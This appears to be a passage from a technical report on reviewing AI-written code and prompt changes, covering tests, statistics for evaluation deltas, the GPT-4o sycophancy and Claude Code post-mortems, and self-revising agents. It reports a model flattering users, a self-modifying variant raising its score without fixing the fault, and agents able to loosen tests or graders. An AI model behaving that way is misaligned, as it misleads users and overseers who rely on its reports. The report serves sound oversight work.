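*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) examined 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java repositories. Pull requests with agent involvement added tests more often than human-written ones of the same size in the same repository, and modified or deleted tests less often. The sample shows no sign of agents deleting tests on a large scale, but it includes only changes that somebody agreed to merge.

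Leaving old tests alone is also risky, because they can still pass when they no longer check the updated behaviour. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark by Shang and colleagues in which three coding agents repaired tests that failed but did worst on these outdated tests, because the agents reacted only to failures. A reviewer can miss them too, because a test that the agent should have changed but didn't is not in the diff.

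The reviewer or the pipeline can expose many of these problems with two test runs. The first runs the old tests on the new code, and any failures should result from the requested change. The second runs the new tests on the old code. Tests for new behaviour should fail in this run, and any that pass are not testing the change.

At the shop, the older test checked that the support agent passed every refund request to staff and took no other action. It fails on the new code, as it should. But the coding agent's edited version checks only that the customer receives a reply, so it would pass even if the support agent refunded a stranger. The reviewer should ask for a test that checks that no money leaves the account when an unidentified customer requests a refund.

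#### The refund function

Because the tests are in doubt, the reviewer has to reason through the critical cases, as most of Rahman's respondents said they do with AI-written code. The function rejects any refund larger than the order total, which supplies the limit missing from the definition of `issue_refund`. But it doesn't subtract refunds the shop has already paid. A customer with a $50 order could request a full refund twice and receive $100, unless the payment company refuses the second request.

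The code looks finished, and the new test passes because it tries only one refund on one order. The reviewer finds the fault by asking what happens if the same order is refunded twice. Other useful questions are what happens if the amount is negative, if the order belongs to someone else, or if the connection drops after the payment but before the confirmation, so that the support agent tries again.

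#### The prompt

The prompt edit is outside the 40 lines and can look like the least technical part of the change. Teams often keep prompts in plain text files that resemble documentation, and tools that sort changes by file type may treat them as documentation. Soualhi and Suleiman's classification puts documentation under maintenance, so a prompt in a text file could easily end up there too. A team can avoid this by giving its prompt files the same path-based approval rule as its permissions.

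For each deleted instruction, the reviewer should ask what behaviour it produced and what will produce that behaviour now. Nothing replaces the instruction to confirm identity, so it should at least be restored. Adding the check to the refund function as well would be safer, so that the function issues a refund only if the shop's login system has confirmed who the customer is. The support agent might overlook an instruction in a long conversation, but it can't bypass a condition in the function's code. The reviewer can also read that condition in the diff and test it.

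For added instructions, reviewers need to ask instead how they could go wrong when applied to a customer nobody had in mind. Suppose an engineer adds an instruction for the support agent to settle simple refunds itself and keep the customer happy. The engineer was thinking of small, recent orders but didn't specify that, so an upset customer with an expensive lost parcel might seem to qualify.

### What the model will do with the new prompt

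The reviewer can make that sentence more precise but still won't know how the model will respond to it. With the refund function, the reviewer can work out the result by following each path through 24 lines. But the result of a prompt depends mostly on the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during its training, which don't appear in the diff.

Judge, Nitzberg and Russell write that an AI system's behaviour is "neither expressed intentionally by designers in software program code nor legible (yet)" from that code (quoted in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026). Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to question AI developers in person about work that AI did for them, and to halt the work if no one can explain it. Even in this demanding examination, the auditors would not expect developers to explain the root causes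 of a model's behaviour.

Two careful reviewers could therefore agree on what the new refund instruction means and both be wrong about its effect. The support agent might start offering refunds to people who had only asked where their parcel was. To find out, the shop has to run the agent with the old and new instructions on the same customer conversations.

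## GPT-4o in 2025 and Claude Code in 2026: reading a change in evaluation scores

When the shop runs its support agent with the old and new instructions, it gets two scores and has to decide what the difference means. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a post-mortem of a release that went wrong at this step. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had done well in tests. Anthropic removed an instruction from Claude Code's prompt in April 2026, though weeks of testing before release had found no problem with it. Neither company says an AI agent wrote its change, but a reviewer would face the same kind of evidence if one had.

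### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to reward or penalise the model's answers during training.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before it launched the GPT-4o update. The offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to prepared prompts, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who try each new model before release said it "felt" slightly off. None of the release checks measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users and agree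 with them. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the evaluation and A/B test results and decided to launch.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon complained of absurd flattery, and OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed ChatGPT's system prompt on Sunday night to limit the damage. It began a full rollback on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours.

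The testers' warning may have been more specific than OpenAI's account suggests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, cite three employees who said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel before the launch to discuss the new version's sycophancy. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Both can be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but in the newspaper's account someone had identified the problem before the launch and was overruled.

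According to four employees, the A/B test showed that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily. One would also expect this result if the model flattered users, so the test couldn't show whether it did. Adding more users would have made the result more precise but wouldn't have solved this problem.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release checks and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches because of qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an early test phase for volunteers and promised to announce small updates. In May 2026, for example, it announced a change of style in its *Model Release Notes*.

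By August 2025, OpenAI was publishing a sycophancy score. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for its successor, where lower is better. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the new model had in effect been trained for the test. Early tests on real conversations give better evidence, with sycophancy falling by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

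### The Claude Code prompt edit of April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces about a month of complaints to three changes. One was an instruction added to Claude Code's system prompt because Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic was about to release, tended to write at length. The instruction limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks, found no regressions, and shipped it with the new model on 16 April.

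While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, a method called ablation. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed the instruction in its 20 April release.

That figure is hard to interpret on its own. Anthropic doesn't say whether the drop is in percentage points or relative to the earlier score, how many cases the evaluation had, or how uncertain the result was. The more evaluations a team runs, the more likely at least one score will fall by chance. But the same drop on two models, while users were complaining, makes chance a less likely explanation. Removing an instruction to be brief also has little downside, so Anthropic didn't need strong evidence to do it.

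The other two changes went wrong for different reasons. On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning, because it sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. Its evaluations had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. The evaluations were right about the direction, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind, and reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March it shipped a bug that made the agent keep discarding its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour. The bug got past human and automated code review and several kinds of test, and Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. An evaluation suite made up of short, fresh tasks could not have triggered it.

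Anthropic now runs a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continues to test individual lines separately. It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review. Changes that might make the agent less capable get a longer trial period and a gradual rollout. More of the company's staff will use the same build as the public, because their own test version helped hide the March bug.

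### Calculating the delta and its uncertainty

At the shop, the engineer has fixed the faults the reviewer found in the diff, and the team has replaced some of its easiest test cases with harder ones. On the revised suite of 500 cases, the current version passes 410 and the proposed version passes 420, so the evaluation delta is again two percentage points.

These totals leave out the most useful information, which is what happened to each case.

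| | Proposed version passes | Proposed version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Current version passes | 390 | 20 |
| Current version fails | 30 | 60 |

A paired comparison works from this table. Each case gets a difference of +1 if it newly passes, −1 if it newly fails and 0 if its result stays the same. With *b* cases newly failing and *c* newly passing out of *n*, the delta is the average of those differences:

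delta = (c − b) / n

Here that is (30 − 20) / 500, or +2.0 points. To judge whether a gain of this size could be luck, the reviewer needs the standard error, which measures how much the delta would typically vary if the shop had happened to write a different 500 cases of the same kind. The variance of the differences is (b + c)/n − ((c − b)/n)². Dividing it by n and taking the square root gives:

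standard error = √(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n

For the shop, the standard error is √(50 − 0.2) / 500, or about 1.4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the delta, from about −0.8 to +4.8 points. The results are therefore consistent with a real gain of nearly five points, no gain, or a slight loss.

Comparing the two totals as if they came from unrelated tests would give a wider interval, from about −2.7 to +6.7. Pairing narrows it because cases that are hard for both versions, or easy for both, cancel out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing whenever two models answer the same questions, since it requires nothing extra.

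Basedash, whose chat agent answers questions about business data, considered switching to a model that cost 70% less. The cheaper model scored 55.9% against 63.1% for the one in use, but the company's old method, which compared averages, could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about ten points. After Basedash switched to paired comparisons, it measured a loss of 7.3 points, with an interval from −14.6 to −0.2, and kept the more expensive model. The upper end of that interval is so close to zero that a few different results could have changed the conclusion.

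A team can calculate in advance how small a difference its suite can detect. Miller gives a formula for the number of cases needed, with an example in which detecting a three-point difference 80% of the time requires 969 cases. At the shop's rate of changed results, 500 cases will reliably reveal a difference of about four points, and detecting a two-point difference would require nearly 2,000. Most prompt edits probably have smaller effects than that. Basedash says most of its own changes move scores by one to three points.

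The formula also assumes the cases are independent. Ten test conversations about the same parcel may all fail for one reason, in which case they are closer to one piece of evidence than ten. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this dependence made the standard error three times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. The shop's reviewer should assume the true uncertainty is at least as wide as the interval, and probably wider.

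### The loss inside the gain

The shop has labelled 40 of its cases "refund policy". In these cases, customers ask whether they qualify for a refund, for example on an opened item or a late return.

| Slice | Cases | Newly failing | Newly passing | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund policy | 40 | 6 | 0 | −15.0 points |
| Everything else | 460 | 14 | 30 | +3.5 points |
| Whole suite | 500 | 20 | 30 | +2.0 points |

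The proposed version is better at most things but worse at refund policy, the subject of the change. Refund policy makes up only 8% of the suite, so a gain elsewhere offsets the loss in the overall score.

Six cases are too few for the standard-error formula to be accurate, but a sign test still works. If the change made no difference, a case that changed its result would be as likely to improve as to get worse. The chance that all six go the same way is then 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. This is the two-sided p-value, which covers both six improvements and six declines. Researchers conventionally treat a p-value below 0.05 as unlikely to be luck. Five cases changing the same way would give about 0.06, so a slice of five cases can't meet that threshold even if every case fails.

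The 0.03 is weaker evidence if the reviewer searched for it. Someone who looks through ten unrelated slices has up to a 27% chance of finding at least one this lopsided by luck. Holm's correction, a standard remedy, multiplies the smallest of ten p-values by ten, which here gives 0.31. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) offers free software that applies this correction across all of a team's comparisons. The refund slice deserves less suspicion than most because the change adds refunds, so the reviewer had reason to choose it before seeing any scores. But if the six cases are six wordings of one question, they count as little more than a single failure.

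The reviewer can settle much of this by reading the six transcripts, the full records of those conversations. This takes perhaps half an hour and can show what the support agent did wrong, which a p-value can't. The transcripts should include tool calls as well as messages to the customer. VS Code's *What 50,000 Runs of a 5-Line Eval Taught Us* (2026) describes 50,974 runs of a test that asked an agent to write a single word to a file. Every model passed most of the time, but some did it in one step while others planned and searched an empty folder first. The average output ranged from 55 tokens (the units of text a model produces) to 3,676. At the shop, the agent could issue two refunds and then send a polite, correct reply, and a test that checks only the reply would mark it as a pass.

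A single edit to a prompt can have opposite effects of this kind. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added general-purpose rules to the prompts of two small models and tested each on three tasks with 30 cases per task. With the rules, Qwen 2.5 went from 4 passes to 22 at extracting data in a fixed format, but fell from 26 to 9 at answering questions with citations and from 20 to 17 at following instructions. Its total over all 90 cases went from 50 to 48, so a team that looked only at the total would have concluded that the edit did almost nothing. The other model, Llama 3, became slightly better at citations with the same rules. Commey used simple prompts and cases generated from templates, so larger models with carefully written prompts may react less strongly.

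### Running each case more than once

A model's answers vary from run to run, so some of the shop's 50 changed results would have changed without any edit. The team can measure this variation by running the current version twice and comparing the results. If 45 cases change between those two runs, most of the 50 changes between the old and new versions are probably ordinary variation too.

The confidence interval already allows for such changes, because they increase both b and c. They matter more when the reviewer looks at individual cases, since any one of the six refund failures might be a fluke. Rerunning only those six would bias the result, because cases picked because they failed will tend to do better the second time, whatever the prompt. The shop should instead run all 40 refund cases several times with both versions.

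Running each case more than once narrows the interval. In an example by Miller where the cases range evenly from impossible to certain, a second run of each case reduces the variance of the score by a third, and four runs halve it. More runs can never reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining uncertainty comes from which cases the team chose to write. The shop should average the runs of each case before comparing the averages. If it counted five runs of 500 cases as 2,500 independent results, the interval would be much too narrow. Miller also advises against lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much its answers vary, just to get steadier scores. The team would then be testing an agent that behaves differently from the one customers use.

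Averages can still hide a problem when money is involved. If a support agent handles a refund correctly in four runs out of five, it scores a respectable-looking 80% on that case, but one customer in five would receive the wrong amount. The shop could require the agent to pass every run for cases that end in a payment.

### Errors by the automated grader

A person can't read thousands of conversations for each pull request, so teams leave most of the scoring to a program or another language model. These graders also make mistakes. In one test at Basedash, the question was whether anyone had violated a discount policy, and the correct answer was no. The grader failed any answer that contained the policy's name, so it rejected correct answers in all 12 trials. In another test, the question was how many accounts met a condition, but the grader checked for the accounts' names.

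A grading error that affects both versions equally cancels out in a paired comparison, since the case fails both before and after the edit. The comparison can mislead when the edit changes something the grader is sensitive to. If the shop's new prompt led the support agent to name the refund policy more often, a grader like the one at Basedash would record a loss that no customer would notice.

OpenAI found a misleading drop in a larger model's score. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a score of 0.868 for avoiding hateful content, down from 0.943 for the previous version. OpenAI investigated and found that the lower score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. The score for extremism fell by the same amount, from 1.000 to 0.925, but the card offers no specific explanation for that drop.

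People are more likely to investigate a bad score than a good one, so grader errors that raise the new version's score tend to go unnoticed. The shop's reviewer should therefore read some of the 30 newly passing cases as well as the six failures. When a person and a grader disagree, the grader may be right. When OpenAI checked its grader of factual claims for GPT-5, people agreed with it 75% of the time, and where they disagreed, the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people had.

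Suppose the reviewer finds that in two of the six refund transcripts the support agent was right and the grader was wrong. In the other four, the agent refunded returns that the shop's policy excludes. With four failures, the sign test gives a p-value of 0.125, which is no longer significant. But the reviewer has confirmed four wrong refunds, and that is reason enough to send the change back.

### Fixed thresholds and comparison with the current version

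Scores can decline for a long time and still clear a pass mark of the kind AWS recommends if nobody raises it. Pan's *Eval Differential as Branch Protection* describes a team that required every prompt change to score above 0.85. The team's average score fell from 0.93 to 0.87 in six weeks, yet every change passed. The same rule would reject an edit that raised an agent's score from 0.80 to 0.84.

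Pan recommends comparing each change with the version it would replace, slice by slice, and blocking it if the score on any slice falls by more than its usual variation between runs. This would have caught the larger drops at that team, but small losses can still add up. If the shop's suite can reliably detect only drops of four points or more, ten changes in a row could each lose one point, and most or all of the comparisons would show no significant difference. To catch this, the shop can also compare each new version with a fixed older release.

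"No significant loss" is also a weaker finding than "no loss", especially with a small suite. A team can decide beforehand how large a loss it will accept. If the shop would tolerate a drop of one point overall, the proposed version qualifies, because its interval goes no lower than −0.8. The refund slice would fail any sensible limit.

Comparing a new version with the current one also can't reveal a fault that both share. OpenAI rolled GPT-4o back to a version from late March. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version was sycophantic too, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged this when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. The difference in sycophancy scores between the March and April versions would have shown only how much worse the problem had become.

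For this reason, some limits should stay fixed. Pan keeps fixed limits on response time, how often an agent refuses requests, and false statements on serious subjects. The shop could add a limit of zero on refunds to people who have not confirmed their identity, regardless of how the current version performs.

### Evaluation checks in a build pipeline

The editor team at Microsoft runs its comparison before the merge, as Kasper (2026) describes in *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code*. When a pull request changes a system prompt, a core tool or anything else that could alter the agent's behaviour, someone adds a label that starts an automated build of the code as it would be after the merge. If the build succeeds, the system publishes a test copy of the agent under its own version number and requests an evaluation of that exact copy. A separate service runs the benchmark and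 writes an analysis, which is linked from the pull request.

The reviewer can then read the evaluation next to the diff. This depends on somebody adding the label, and Kasper doesn't describe anything that stops a merge when the results are bad. The evaluation informs the decision without imposing one, a distinction that Ge and colleagues make.

A tutorial by Anthropic describes a check that does block the merge. It protects a file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads before working on a project. Every night, and whenever a pull request changes that file, the pipeline gives Claude Code 20 to 50 tasks taken from past work. In the tutorial's example, an insurer's instructions tell the agent not to log the contents of requests or responses, because they may hold personal data. An engineer deletes that instruction to shorten the file. It looks redundant because other safeguards already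 keep data tagged as personal out of the logs. The pipeline then asks Claude Code to add logging to a page that shows a claim's status, and applies five checks to the result.

| Requirement | Result without the deleted line |
|---|---|
| The project's tests pass | Pass |
| The code follows the project's style rules | Pass |
| No line has disappeared from the existing tests | Pass |
| No data tagged as personal appears in the logs | Pass |
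| The response itself does not appear in the logs | Fail |

The response contained a free-text note with a customer's name and phone number, and nobody had tagged the note as personal. The failed check blocks the merge and shows the reviewer the log entry that caused the failure, so the line goes back in. The shop's coding agent deleted a similar line about confirming a customer's identity. The shop's evaluation suite would catch the deletion only if it had a case in which a stranger asks about someone else's order.

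The tutorial's script removes the checks from the agent's copy of the project, so the agent can't write code to fit them. But the script takes those checks from the same branch as the proposed change, so a pull request could loosen a check and then pass it. The evaluation files therefore need the same separate approval that Soualhi and Suleiman recommend for the files that control testing.

The tutorial requires every task to pass, though Anthropic notes that a suite of this size may need a lower threshold. If an agent passes each of 50 tasks 98% of the time, it will pass all 50 in only 36% of runs. When a check fails most nights for no reason, engineers learn to rerun it until it passes and soon stop taking its failures seriously.

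Other tools have the comparison built in. Microsoft offers a component for GitHub pipelines that runs two or more versions of an agent, treats one as the baseline, and reports whether the differences are larger than chance would explain. It is still in preview, and Microsoft suggests not running it on every commit because of the cost. Basedash has a command that returns 0 to the pipeline for an improvement or no reliable change, 1 for a significant loss, and 2 if the test cases, test data or grader differ between the two runs, since the scores are then not comparable. Basedash says this last check has prevented more bad conclusions than its confidence intervals have. The command also raises an alarm if the agent fails any of a few very easy cases that every model used to pass, regardless of the average score.

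### Who may override a result

OpenAI's testers could express a doubt in April 2025, but the company gave more weight to good scores. Under its new rule, an objection like theirs can block a launch. The shop can adopt the same rule by letting the reviewer refuse a version that has passed every automated check, even without a number to support the refusal. The downside is small, because a mistaken refusal delays the refund tool by only a few days.

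Approving a version that has failed a check needs stricter conditions, since the request usually comes from the people who most want the release. Anthropic's tutorial leaves approval to the team that owns the change, so there is no independent judgement. *Eval Gate Operations*, the working rules of the shopping-rewards company Fetch Rewards, makes a central team responsible for the graders and the rules for thresholds, while each product team decides which graders apply to its work. Anyone who changes how a grader scores has to confirm in the pull request that they have recalculated the thresholds or scheduled the recalculation. Fetch leaves this to human review because a script can't reliably tell a harmless rewording from one that shifts every score.

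If someone believes a failing case is wrong, it is better to correct the case and rerun both versions than to override the result. Sometimes the loss is real and the team wants the change anyway, as when Anthropic accepted slightly lower intelligence for shorter waits. That is a business decision and, as with any other approval, someone other than the engineer who requested the change should make it and record which loss they accepted and why.

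Basedash made a reasoned exception to its own rule of thumb when it released a prompt rewrite with an uncertain overall gain of 3.6 points (interval −2.4 to +12.0). The rewrite was meant to fix particular weaknesses, and scores rose by 45 points for ambiguous questions and 22 for handling users' corrections. Basedash doesn't give intervals for those two gains, and slices are usually small. But it had chosen the two slices before the test, and the overall result showed no sign of a large loss elsewhere.

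The shop's reviewer has no such case for an exception. The two-point gain is uncertain, the loss is in the task the change was supposed to add, and in four transcripts the support agent paid out against policy. The reviewer sends the change back, and the team keeps those four conversations in the suite, with the correct outcome written down, so every later version has to pass them.

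## The Darwin Gödel Machine: when changes are accepted on test scores alone

The shop's coding agent now has to try again. It could write a dozen versions of the prompt, run the evaluation suite on each, and open a pull request with the highest scorer, and the reviewer would never see the others. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 research system, searched this way. A coding agent repeatedly rewrote its own code, and benchmark scores determined which versions it was most likely to build on. Nobody approved the individual changes.

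### How the agent rewrote itself

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the original Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Nobody can prove this for most changes to a real AI system, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with tests. The researchers began with a simple coding agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. The agent could change its own code, including its prompts and tools, but not the language model it ran on.

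The system ran for 80 iterations, each of which produced one new variant:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier variants.
2. A separate model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes that improvement into its own code, which creates the new variant.
4. The variant attempts 10 programming tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts 50 more, and on one benchmark the strongest variants go on to 200.
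5. The variant joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The choice of parent is random, with weights that depend on a variant's score and on *n*, the number of working variants already made from it:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

A variant that solves half its tasks and has no descendants gets a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of one that solves a fifth. Once the first variant has four working descendants, its weight falls to 0.1. The search therefore favours high scorers but can still pick others, which seems to have helped. Two ancestors of the best agent on one benchmark scored below their own parents. When Zhang and colleagues always built on the top scorer instead, the final score on that benchmark was 39.7% rather than 50.0%.

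### What improved

That benchmark was SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can fix real issues from open-source Python projects. The agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% in a run that took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. These are 2025 results from models that their makers have since replaced.

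The agent's changes to itself were the kind a human engineer might have made. It let its editor show selected lines and replace a particular piece of text. It also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. Sakana AI, which took part in the research, also lists a step for validating patches and a history of failed attempts in its account, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*.

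Some of these improvements were clearly general. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which the search had never used, against 14.2% for the original agent. The gains from the Polyglot run carried over less well. Its best agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0%, and when Zhang and colleagues ran it with two other models, it beat the original agent on Polyglot by only 1.3 and 1.2 points. Differences that small could easily be chance, though Zhang and colleagues count them as evidence that the gains carry over between models.

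The researchers ran all of this in isolated test environments with time limits and did not deploy the agents. Sakana AI reports that in a separate experiment, a variant raised its score without fixing the fault being measured, and that people caught this because the system recorded every change.

### The best of many equal variants

The 38.0% score on Polyglot came from the 50 tasks that the search had used to compare variants. On the full benchmark the same agent scored 30.7%, so its gain over the original agent shrank from 24.0 points to 16.5. The full benchmark includes those 50 tasks, so the gain on the rest was even smaller. The original agent scored almost the same on both sets, so the 50 tasks were not simply easier.

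Part of the explanation is probably luck, because the highest of many scores tends to be a lucky one. Suppose the shop's coding agent writes 16 new prompts, each exactly as good as the current one. The standard error of a single comparison on the shop's 500 cases was 1.4 points. Some of that error comes from luck in the current version's score, which affects all 16 comparisons equally. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found that roughly half the variance comes from the individual candidate. If the same is true at the shop, luck gives each prompt's score a standard deviation of 1.4 × √0.5, or about 1.0 point. The highest score among 4 equally good candidates averages 1.03 standard deviations above their mean, and the highest among 16 averages 1.77.

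| Equally good prompts tried | Average apparent gain of the best, 500 cases | Average apparent gain of the best, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 4 | 1.0 points | 3.2 points |
| 16 | 1.8 points | 5.6 points |

The shop's reviewer sent back a change that had gained 2.0 points. If it had been the best of 16 attempts, luck alone could have produced nearly all of that gain. The confidence interval doesn't account for this selection, because its formula assumes that nobody chose the version for its results on these cases.

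Hu and Tang measured the effect in small language models that rewrote their own instructions for up to 20 rounds, with four candidates per round. They also scored the results on 600 questions that the models never used for selection. The final selection score overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the selection set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. In one setting, where the model sorted bank customers' messages by topic, its selection score rose by 12.5 points while its accuracy on the other questions did not improve. The tasks were short and had fixed answers, so the size of the effect may differ for agents that write code or talk to customers.

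Stricter rules for accepting changes didn't improve results in these experiments. Hu and Tang tried requiring a statistically significant gain, and also tried choosing a winner on half the questions and confirming it on the other half. Over whole runs, neither rule did better than keeping whichever version scored higher, partly because strict rules also reject real improvements. For a deploy gate, it is probably better to let the search run freely and then test its final result on cases the search didn't use.

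### When the author can see the score

Selection produces a misleading delta even if the coding agent knows nothing about the cases. If the agent can read them, it can also fit its change to them. Suppose that in one of the shop's cases, a customer returns opened headphones. The agent could pass the case by adding an instruction that opened headphones are not refundable, but a customer with an opened coffee machine would still get the wrong answer. This can happen without anyone intending it, because an agent told to fix a list of failures will naturally fix those failures, and a reviewer may find each new instruction reasonable.

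Giving the coding agent access to the grader is worse, because the agent can then raise the score just by loosening a rule, as it can with its own tests. When the author of a change controls the cases or the scoring, the reviewer can't tell from the score difference alone how much the product improved.

Zhang and colleagues kept some of this independence, because the agent could not modify the procedure that chose parents and maintained the archive. But the model that proposed improvements read the benchmark's private tests and their results. The researchers inspected the logs and code changes by hand and saw no sign that variants had memorised particular tests. The transfer from SWE-bench to Polyglot supports this finding, since memorised answers would have been useless on Polyglot.

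### Keeping the evaluation independent

The shop can keep its hidden cases and graders in a separate repository and run them with a service that the coding agent has no credentials for. The service would return totals without the conversations. This makes failures harder to fix, because the agent can't tell from a score of "37 of 40" which customer received the wrong refund. The agent therefore also needs a set of cases it may read. The service should limit the number of runs, because totals also leak information if the agent can request them hundreds of times.

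Some research systems already divide their cases in this way. In *Embodied Turing Machines* (2026), coding agents debug a robot's control code on one set of episodes and compete on another. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) reserves a fixed set of tasks before the agent starts to revise itself. Results on those tasks are never used in later revisions, and for one of the methods tested, the tasks are also separate from the cases used to decide whether to accept a change. This extra set matters because any set used repeatedly to choose between versions becomes a selection set, even if the agent can't read it.

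Changes to the tests need their own pull request. Adding refunds is a legitimate reason to add test cases, so the team should approve those first, run the current version on them to get a new baseline, and then evaluate the change to the support agent. This adds a second review and some waiting. The current version will fail the refund cases until the new version replaces it, and the pipeline has to treat those failures as expected.

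Finally, someone other than the coding agent should run the old and new versions on fresh cases before approval. Hu and Tang tested this with 64 unused questions. Scoring the first and latest instructions on them took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the search had used. This removed the average bias from the reported gain and reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still too large to confirm a small improvement.

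At the shop, 64 fresh cases would give a standard error of nearly four points. They could expose a prompt that was overfitted to the old suite, but they couldn't confirm a gain of two points. If a staff member needs five minutes to write down the right outcome for each conversation, the set takes more than five hours to prepare. The team can also use it for this purpose only once, because the cases are no longer fresh if the coding agent revises the prompt after a bad result and tries them again.

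A much easier measure is to log every evaluation run and show the number of runs in the pull request. A reviewer who knows that a two-point gain is the best of 16 attempts will give it far less weight than one from a single attempt.

### Self-revising agents in 2026

Later research is mixed on whether agents improve when they revise themselves. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites earlier studies in which gains shrank or disappeared on new tasks. (A harness is everything around the model, such as its prompts, tools and memory.) In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let three models revise their harnesses for a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. When the models had no access to the tests, their average score fell from 68.2% to 67.4%. They averaged 72.3% when they kept the original harness,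 made five attempts at each task and chose the best. Revision did help in long games, where it beat a search with a fixed harness by 80% on one benchmark at the same budget.

*HarnessBank* (2026) reports more encouraging results for self-revision. To address selection by chance, the system picks a winner on training tasks and scores it once on a sealed test. Six gains held up on tasks the agent had never seen, with p-values from below 0.0001 to 0.033. Agents can therefore make real improvements to themselves, but the score that guided the search is poor evidence of those improvements.

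*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes Hope, a working agent that talks to the public on seven channels and edits its own core code. Over 161 days, that code received 1,085 commits (saved changes), nearly seven a day, and Hope wrote 94.2% of them. People can suggest changes, but Hope decides which to pursue. A panel of AI models then reviews each diff, and it recently blocked 63.5% of attempts. The human operator has an emergency stop, a spending limit and the power to roll back changes, but doesn't approve them individually.

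The panel evidently blocks many changes, but the block rate doesn't show whether it blocks the right ones. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that AI reviewers can share the agent's blind spots. The operator's controls also work best on faults that someone notices, so an emergency stop is little use against a change that makes the agent perform slightly worse for weeks.

Companies are starting to sell similar features. Anthropic's *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* describes a startup that uses customer feedback to improve its agents. In November 2026, AWS announced Kiro Crews, a workspace where coding agents learn from one another's mistakes and successes (Wheatley, 2026, *At re:Invent, AWS accelerates agentic coding with mathematical bug-hunting tools*).

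Another AWS product, AgentCore, reads records of an agent's real conversations and proposes new system prompts and tool descriptions. Customers can test a proposal on prepared cases or on live traffic. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore launches capabilities for optimizing agent performance in preview* (2026) states that "Every recommendation requires your approval before it ships". The feature left preview in June.

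| System | What it revises | What decides | Does a person approve each change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code, prompts and tools | Benchmark scores and a check that it can still edit code | No |
| *Embodied Turing Machines* | A robot's control code | A set margin over the current code on validation episodes | No |
| Hope | Its own code, prompts and tools | A panel of AI reviewers | No, but an operator can stop it or roll it back |
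| AgentCore | An agent's prompt and tool descriptions | Evaluations, then the customer | Yes |

AWS's general guidance also opposes letting agents change themselves while they run. *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* warns that noisy feedback can make an agent worse and that a bad automatic update reaches every running copy at once. It recommends testing alternatives offline and rolling out the best one gradually. The rollout advice is sound, but the best performer's score will be too high for the reasons above, so the team should retest that version on fresh cases before deciding.

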